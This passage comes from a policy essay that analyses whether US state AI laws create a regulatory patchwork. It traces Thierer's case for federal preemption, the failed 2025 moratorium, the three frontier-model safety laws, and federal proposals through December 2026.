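Two laws are also enough to create a patchwork if they impose conflicting requirements on the same company. States can share a concern and still write incompatible rules about it. Hayden argues that the laws show an "emerging consensus" because they share concerns such as transparency, safety and accountability, but he accepts that their definitions vary.

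Therapy chatbots are an example from his own survey. Utah lets a company offer a mental health chatbot if it tells users they are not talking to a person, labels advertisements and does not sell identifiable data. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients. A company cannot sell the same product in both states, so it has to block users in Illinois or redesign the service. Thierer and Kolas make a good point when they describe several separate patchworks, with chatbots and pricing software as the leading cases. This is a better argument than their total of 1,500 bills.

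Winters and Weiland mostly attack a different claim, that large Democratic states dominate AI policy. They found that 62% of the 219 laws in the Vanderbilt database came from states that Trump won in 2024. California ranked first for active bills but only 12th for bills signed. The timing of their data weakens this point, because the database was last updated on 11 August 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53 in September and New York's signed the RAISE Act in December. A ranking by number of laws also gives those two laws on frontier models the same weight as a law creating a study committee, though they matter far more to AI developers.

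They also note that 1,000 AI bills are only about 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 bills that states consider each year. That puts the volume in perspective, but an AI company's costs depend on the laws that apply to it, not on the total number of bills.

### Did 2026 change the picture?

Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, supports broad federal preemption but does not think the number of state AI bills in 2025 is strong evidence of a patchwork. In *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that the "vast majority" of the 2025 bills were harmless. Some, for example, set up committees or made people liable for distributing AI-generated child pornography. He thought the January 2026 bills were different because many would regulate companies directly, on subjects including liability, pricing, companion chatbots and child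 safety, and states were taking several approaches to each.

Some of his examples would be hard to comply with together. A Florida bill would let companies offer companion chatbots if they check users' ages and remind them every 60 minutes that they are not talking to a human. A Tennessee bill would make it a serious felony to train a model to act as a companion. If both passed, a developer could not comply with both by adding a notice or blocking some users, because the Tennessee bill applies to training.

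Ball was partly forecasting, since he was writing about proposals two weeks into the year. He describes three ways state law usually develops. States may converge on nearly identical laws. They may settle on a few frameworks, with the strictest becoming the national standard in practice, as he says happened with data privacy. Or they may produce a true patchwork with no common pattern, which he calls "perhaps even likely" for AI.

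The second of these is close to what Thierer calls the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. In his May 2025 testimony, he pairs it with the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of companies to follow European Union rules worldwide. Thierer uses the term loosely, for "excessive state and local mandates" in general. In the stricter sense, with companies following California's rules nationwide, a Sacramento Effect would replace a patchwork with a single standard.

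In *The State of State AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) saw the frontier-model bills as the test of whether a patchwork would form. The large states could create the patchwork that Thierer's side feared if their bills diverged, or lay the groundwork for a common standard if they converged. By July 2026, three states had passed frontier-model laws.

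### Could one programme satisfy California, New York and Illinois?

The three laws use the same template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report before releasing a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

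| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, later amended | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
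| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives 15 days for Illinois as well. But the law firm Cooley (2026) and the bill's sponsor, in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* (2026), say 72 hours.

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028 that a thief has copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and that people have been injured as a result. Illinois's SB 315 lists this as a critical safety incident. The developer must report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and to California by 21 March. If it sends all three reports by Thursday morning, it meets every deadline, and California's law does not penalise early reports.

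The same approach works for the other differences. A developer can hire an auditor for Illinois without breaking any rule in California or New York. It can also give all its staff the anonymous reporting channel that Illinois requires, with monthly updates for employees who raise concerns. One programme built to the strictest version of each rule would satisfy all three states. Some duplication would remain, because the developer would still deal with three sets of officials and would have to disclose its ownership and pay fees in both New York and Illinois.

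Lawyers who advise these companies largely agree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard" but warns developers to plan for the state-specific rules. DLA Piper (2026) describes them as "very similar" apart from the audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to work out how their Illinois programme can fit with those for the other two states.

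The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent $100 million on training, but the final version uses California's thresholds. CSIS attributes this convergence partly to coordination between state lawmakers and to the same few companies and advocacy groups taking part in each debate. It also finds that the most burdensome proposals failed, while those closer to existing industry practice passed.

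In the Lawfare article, Frazier and Thierer used the RAISE Act to predict that AI labs would soon need "different auditors in different states", each applying different measures. So far that has not happened. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiation and industry pressure. That leaves Illinois as the only state with one. The prediction could still come true, since a Michigan bill would also require audits and has different thresholds. A future federal standard could also make compliance differ among the three laws. All three let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own.

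The frontier laws are good evidence for a Sacramento Effect but not for a patchwork. Because a developer normally has one safety framework for the whole country, an audit for Illinois examines practices that affect users everywhere. But these laws are an unusually easy case, because they apply to a handful of rich companies that already published much of the required information voluntarily, and because the states copied from one another. Companies that make chatbots or pricing software are more numerous, often smaller, and subject to rules that vary more.

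### What does compliance cost?

Neither side has shown what differences between state laws cost. In his May 2025 testimony, Thierer asked the committee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who faces "hundreds of different regulatory definitions". The footnotes cite an essay on the cost of AI legislation and an article about start-ups, but the testimony gives no figure for compliance costs. The Lawfare article quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told senators that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules. He was answering a hypothetical question, and a year later OpenAI endorsed the third of the frontier laws.

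*When it Comes to AI Policy*, the New York State Senate's direct reply to that article, accuses Frazier and Thierer of "exaggerating the costs of regulation and minimizing the costs of having none". It is fair to ask that both costs be weighed, but without figures the accusation is no better supported than the claim it answers.

A useful estimate would separate the cost of the rules from the cost of the differences between them. Suppose a safety programme costs a company $5 million a year under one state's law and $5.5 million under three. The patchwork then costs $500,000 a year, and a federal law with the same requirements would save only that. To save the other $5 million, Congress would have to remove the requirements.

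For frontier developers, the extra cost of each new state is probably small compared with their revenue. Cooley notes that they can meet many of the disclosure rules with the model cards they already publish, which are technical summaries of a model and its safety tests. The audits are the most likely exception, and they do not begin until 2028. Small companies are exempt from the heaviest frontier duties, so laws on chatbots, hiring or pricing are a bigger concern for the dorm-room entrepreneur. Thierer's concern is plausible for small firms because they have fewer customers across whom to spread the cost of legal advice, but the lack of figures also matters most for these firms.

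## How would federal preemption work, and what became of the 2025 moratorium?

Federal law can displace state law in three ways. Congress can state in a statute that it overrides state law (express preemption). A court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, for instance because nobody could obey both (conflict preemption). Or a court can find that Congress meant to leave a whole subject to the federal government (field preemption). Congress has passed no general AI law for state laws to conflict with, so Thierer's proposals rely on express preemption. The House of Representatives passed a broad version in May 2025, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it six weeks later by 99 votes to 1.

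### The learning period moratorium

Thierer's January 2024 post called for preemption without explaining what form it should take. He proposed a form on 29 May 2024 in a paper for the R Street Institute, which he attached the next week to his testimony for *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), a hearing of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Congress would declare a "learning period moratorium" that would restrain both the federal government and the states. The moratorium would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and "open-ended algorithmic liability", and would preempt state and local rules that interfere with a national market in AI services.

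Thierer expected the moratorium to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and to give policymakers time to learn which problems need new rules. Existing law would still apply. He accepted that states should keep control of some fields, including education, insurance and law enforcement. If a national framework proved impossible, he wanted states to agree on common light rules, perhaps through a compact. The paper gives no length for the moratorium.

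Thierer's main model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access and from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. A state could still tax an online sale as it taxed the same sale in a shop. His proposal extends this idea to regulation. A state could apply its ordinary laws to AI but could not single it out.

Congress first passed the tax ban for three years and let states that already taxed internet access continue. It then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The precedent shows that Congress can hold states back while a market develops, but a temporary ban can become permanent. Taxes are also an easier case than safety rules, because losing a tax reduces a state's revenue, while losing a safety rule may leave someone unprotected. Thierer's other example, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments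 Act of 2004, concerns safety, but it limits federal regulators of human spaceflight rather than states.

By the following spring, Thierer was presenting the moratorium as a second-best option. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, comments he sent to a House working group on 3 April 2025, he said that Congress would ideally preempt state barriers comprehensively. But he doubted that its members could agree on a federal framework, and he said a moratorium offered "a way out of this predicament" because they could pass it without one. At a minimum, he wanted the moratorium to block state regulation of frontier models' capabilities, which SB 1047 would have imposed. He also wanted Congress to consider extending it to discrimination laws like Colorado's.

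### What the House text would have blocked

The moratorium reached Congress in May 2025 as part of H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", a large package of tax cuts and spending changes. The House Energy and Commerce Committee attached it to a $500 million upgrade of the Commerce Department's computer systems. In an interview excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer said he had floated the idea in 2024 but had written none of the bill's language. He praised the moratorium as "an ambitious approach". He also supported it on 21 May in his testimony for *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, comparing it to the 1998 tax act. The House passed the bill the next day.

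The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Its definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to include an ordinary credit score. It covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision.

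The moratorium exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, reasonable fees, and provisions that carry a criminal penalty. The most important exception was for requirements in general laws that treat AI the same as other systems with comparable functions.

Three examples show how these rules would have worked:

- **The Colorado AI Act.** Its duties applied specifically to AI systems and carried no criminal penalty, so Colorado could not have enforced them. An analysis by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, names the act as the kind of law that the moratorium seemed to target. The state's ordinary discrimination law would have survived.
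- **A fraud statute.** Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to sell shares in a company that does not exist. A law against deceiving investors applies whether the swindler uses a chatbot, a letter or a telephone, so the state could still have enforced it.
- **A deepfake law.** If a state made it a crime to share AI-generated sexual images of a real person, the criminal-penalty exception would have saved that provision. If the law only let the victim sue, and only over images made with AI, the moratorium would probably have blocked it. A law that covered faked images however they were made would have had a better chance.

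Fraud statutes were less clearly exempt than they seem, because the bill joined its first three exceptions with "and". On a literal reading, a law had to satisfy all three, including the requirement that its main purpose was to help AI, and no fraud statute has that purpose. A state could have argued that a fraud statute does not regulate AI at all, and a court might have avoided a reading that left the exception for general laws with almost no effect. Frazier and Thierer treated the exceptions as separate in their June 2025 guide to the moratorium, and so did critics, but a state would still have had to win that argument in court.

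The guide also contains advice that would not have worked. Frazier and Thierer suggest that, instead of banning AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems". But the moratorium covered those systems too, and its exception required a state to treat them the same as systems *outside* the covered categories. Thierer described the text correctly in a statement for Tech Policy Press's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, where he said that the moratorium would "rightly" limit "backdoor AI regulation" through rules on automated decisions.

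It was also unclear whether the moratorium would block state privacy laws. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) examined state laws one by one and thought the moratorium would probably void an Illinois law on AI in hiring and a Utah law requiring some chatbots to identify themselves. Haykel also considered a Texas privacy law at risk because it lets people opt out of automated profiling. Frazier and Thierer expected general privacy laws to survive. Both views can be right, since a court could have blocked the opt-out and kept most of the Texas law.

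The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Hayden counted 33 laws that place specific duties on developers or deployers. Public Citizen's number is higher partly because it includes deepfake bans and rules for self-driving vehicles.

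The House text also went well beyond Thierer's 2024 paper. It restrained only the states, applied to laws already in force, and had no exemption for education, insurance or law enforcement. In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, the journalist Gideon Lichfield (2025) supported a narrow moratorium on rules for AI developers, an idea he attributed to Thierer. He opposed the House version because most state laws govern how people use AI, and he compared these laws to speed limits, which do not tell carmakers what to build. But he understated the scope of Thierer's position, because the April 2025 comments had also suggested blocking laws like Colorado's, which bind the companies that use AI.

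### How the Senate removed it

The House had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes from these bills any provision that is not mainly about the budget, so a ban on state laws was clearly open to challenge.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore proposed a text on 5 June that would have required states to pause their AI laws to receive certain federal broadband grants. He also dropped the exception for criminal penalties, as Haykel points out, so a state could have risked its grant even by making sexual deepfakes a crime. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted the funding condition. Thierer told the news service MLex that the change probably made the moratorium "more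 palatable under the Byrd rule". According to the R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*, he considered reconciliation the realistic route, though not the preferable one, and wanted Congress to follow up with a federal framework.

The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a state with AI laws would lose access only to a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text endangered the whole $42 billion broadband programme. If the smaller figure was right, states would have received only about $10 million each on average, and California could easily have refused the money and kept its laws. The result would have been a patchwork, with only some states accepting the funding. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025),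 an article by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concluded that the Senate version "was not a moratorium at all". If Cantwell was right, states would have found the pressure much harder to resist.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws protecting children and performers. On 30 June she and Cruz announced a compromise, which Axios called "watered down" in *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). Thierer welcomed it the same day in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, published by the R Street Institute.

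| Version | Whom it restrained | Length | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer's paper, May 2024 | Federal, state and local regulators | Not stated | Education, insurance, law enforcement |
| House text, May 2025 | States and local governments | 10 years | General laws, criminal penalties |
| Cruz's text, 5 June 2025 | States seeking certain broadband money | 10 years | General laws |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, 30 June 2025 | States seeking certain broadband money | 5 years | Added children's online safety and people's name, image and likeness |

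Blackburn abandoned the deal that night. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she said the text could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She opposed blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own rules on children's safety and online privacy.

Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn, Cantwell and others that removed the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Still, Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

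The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributes its failure to "serious drafting flaws and procedural issues". Those problems did hurt, but Blackburn's statement suggests that better drafting would not have been enough, because she wanted federal protections first. Thierer had hoped that a moratorium would spare Congress the argument over a federal framework, but the lack of a framework became a main reason to reject the moratorium.

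In a post on Medium, he wrote that the defeat would "hobble" Americans' ability to enjoy the benefits of computing and the country's ability to compete abroad.

### Would consumers have lost protection?

Haykel accepted that preemption could help small companies and make rules consistent, but he objected that the moratorium would create a "regulatory vacuum" by removing state rules without adding federal ones. Frazier and Thierer reply that Congress did the same in the 1990s, when it overrode state taxes and telecommunications rules without replacing them and left existing law to govern the market.

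This answer works for taxes but not for most of the other precedents in their guide. Congress stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration still regulated safety. Federal rules displace some state requirements for medical devices, but the Food and Drug Administration reviews the devices. Where Congress has overridden state safety rules, it has usually left a federal regulator with power over the same risk, but frontier models had no such regulator in 2025.

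Cantwell objected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". Thierer had already argued in his May testimony that laws on deception, civil rights and defective products would still protect consumers. He also noted that Congress could still pass AI laws during the moratorium and had just approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act against non-consensual sexual images, including deepfakes.

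Existing law covers many harms after they happen, but it often does not require disclosure or testing beforehand. Neil Chilson, whom Lichfield quotes, thought that states could easily rewrite a chatbot-disclosure law to cover all similar systems, whether or not they use AI. That might work for some disclosures, but a rule that a chatbot must say it is not human has no obvious equivalent for other software. The moratorium would therefore not have legalised fraud or discrimination, as its supporters argued, but it would have removed rules designed to reveal them, as its critics argued.

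### Federalism and the drone post

The legal site Just Security called the moratorium an "unprecedented" intrusion into the states' police powers, their traditional authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. Thierer answers with the Constitution's commerce clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states. In his *AI at a Crossroads* testimony of September 2025, he argued that the founders gave Congress this power so it could remove barriers that states would otherwise put up. Thierer said that the common defense of state legislation, that states are laboratories where one can try a policy and others can learn from it, fails when one or two large states effectively set the rule for everyone.

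That argument applies better to frontier models than to the many state laws that affect only what happens within the state. Lichfield also argues that if the aim of a learning period is to learn how to regulate AI, lawmakers would learn more from 50 states trying different laws than from a pause.

The Technology Liberation Front had published a post more favorable to state power on 7 August 2023, welcoming new FAA guidance on drones. The blog's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* feed shows no author, but the *State Aviation Journal* carries the same text under the name of Brent Skorup, a legal scholar, so the view was not Thierer's.

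In *Good FAA Update on State and Local Rules for Drone Airspace*, Skorup (2023) was pleased that updated FAA guidance recognised some state authority over the "immediate reaches" of a property, the air just above the ground. He relied on *United States v. Causby*, a Supreme Court case that treated this airspace as belonging to the landowner. He wrote that the guidance protected "property rights and federalism" and also helped the drone industry, which had been unsure for a decade how low drones could fly. He expected states to use their authority for "certain, limited prohibitions" around places such as homes, stadiums and prisons.

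Skorup did not reject federal preemption. Jones Day's *FAA Updates Stance on Preemption of Drone Laws* (2023) reports that the same guidance allows only the FAA to regulate aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace. His position and Thierer's are compatible if Congress regulates national systems and the states regulate local effects. That division would leave a drone over a garden to the state it is in, and a frontier model, which is used everywhere at once, to Congress. But it should also let a state regulate how a local employer uses hiring software, which the House text would have prevented. The drone post also suggests that an industry can accept local rules if it knows where federal authority ends.

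The House text also had a narrower constitutional problem. The Yale Journal on Regulation, discussing *Murphy v. NCAA*, says Congress "cannot forbid the states from passing a law". That 2018 Supreme Court decision struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorising sports betting but did not ban the betting itself. The House moratorium similarly restricted states without setting any rule for companies. Supporters could answer that it barred only enforcement and gave companies a right to operate free of state AI rules. The Court in *Murphy* explained the federal ban on state airline rules in much the same way. Cruz's version largely avoided the problem because a state could turn down the money.

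### Thierer's narrower proposal

After the defeat, Thierer told Congress that it could try the moratorium again or preempt particular kinds of state law. In his September testimony, he explained the second option in much more detail than before. Congress would preempt state rules on frontier models and leave their safety to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would also stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic discrimination. A standing working group would help states agree on common definitions for other subjects, such as child safety. States would keep their general laws and could regulate AI in policing, schools and elections.

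Congress could add "light-touch" federal rules, including transparency requirements or "tailored" liability. This version addresses several objections to the moratorium because it is narrower and makes a federal body responsible for frontier safety. Thierer bases it on a distinction between developing AI, which Congress should oversee, and using it, which states could police after harm occurs. But an employer's yearly audit of its hiring software checks how the software is used, so blocking that audit depends on his objection to regulating before harm, not on this distinction.

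### From the defence bill to December 2026

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025. According to the Center for American Progress, House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 24 November, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Federalism* that the sponsors had not yet published the text. A draft executive order against state AI laws also leaked. Schneier on Security reports that opposition, including from Republican state leaders, delayed the order for a few weeks. Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

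President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, much as Cruz had proposed. He also called for draft legislation to preempt state AI laws, except those on subjects such as child safety and state governments' own use of AI.

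An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that. The task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law already violates the Constitution or a federal statute. Thierer noted in September testimony that a state law may be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce far outweighs its local benefits. But that is hard to prove. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the farms affected were in other states. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act, but by October 2026 the case had produced only an agreed pause in enforcement.

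In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the legislation it wanted. Blackburn released a rival draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Thierer said "must be wholly rejected". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes his complaints about the draft's "countless new mandates", open-ended liability and openness to nationalising AI labs. These complaints all concern the draft's strictness, which suggests that in 2026 he still cared more about light regulation than about a single national rule.

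In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft with three years of preemption, the same length as the original internet tax ban. Later proposals moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compared three of them: a revised bill from Trahan, one from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal AI regulator, and none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by 4 December. If one did, companies would face new federal rules on top of the state ones, the result Thierer had warned of in January 2024.
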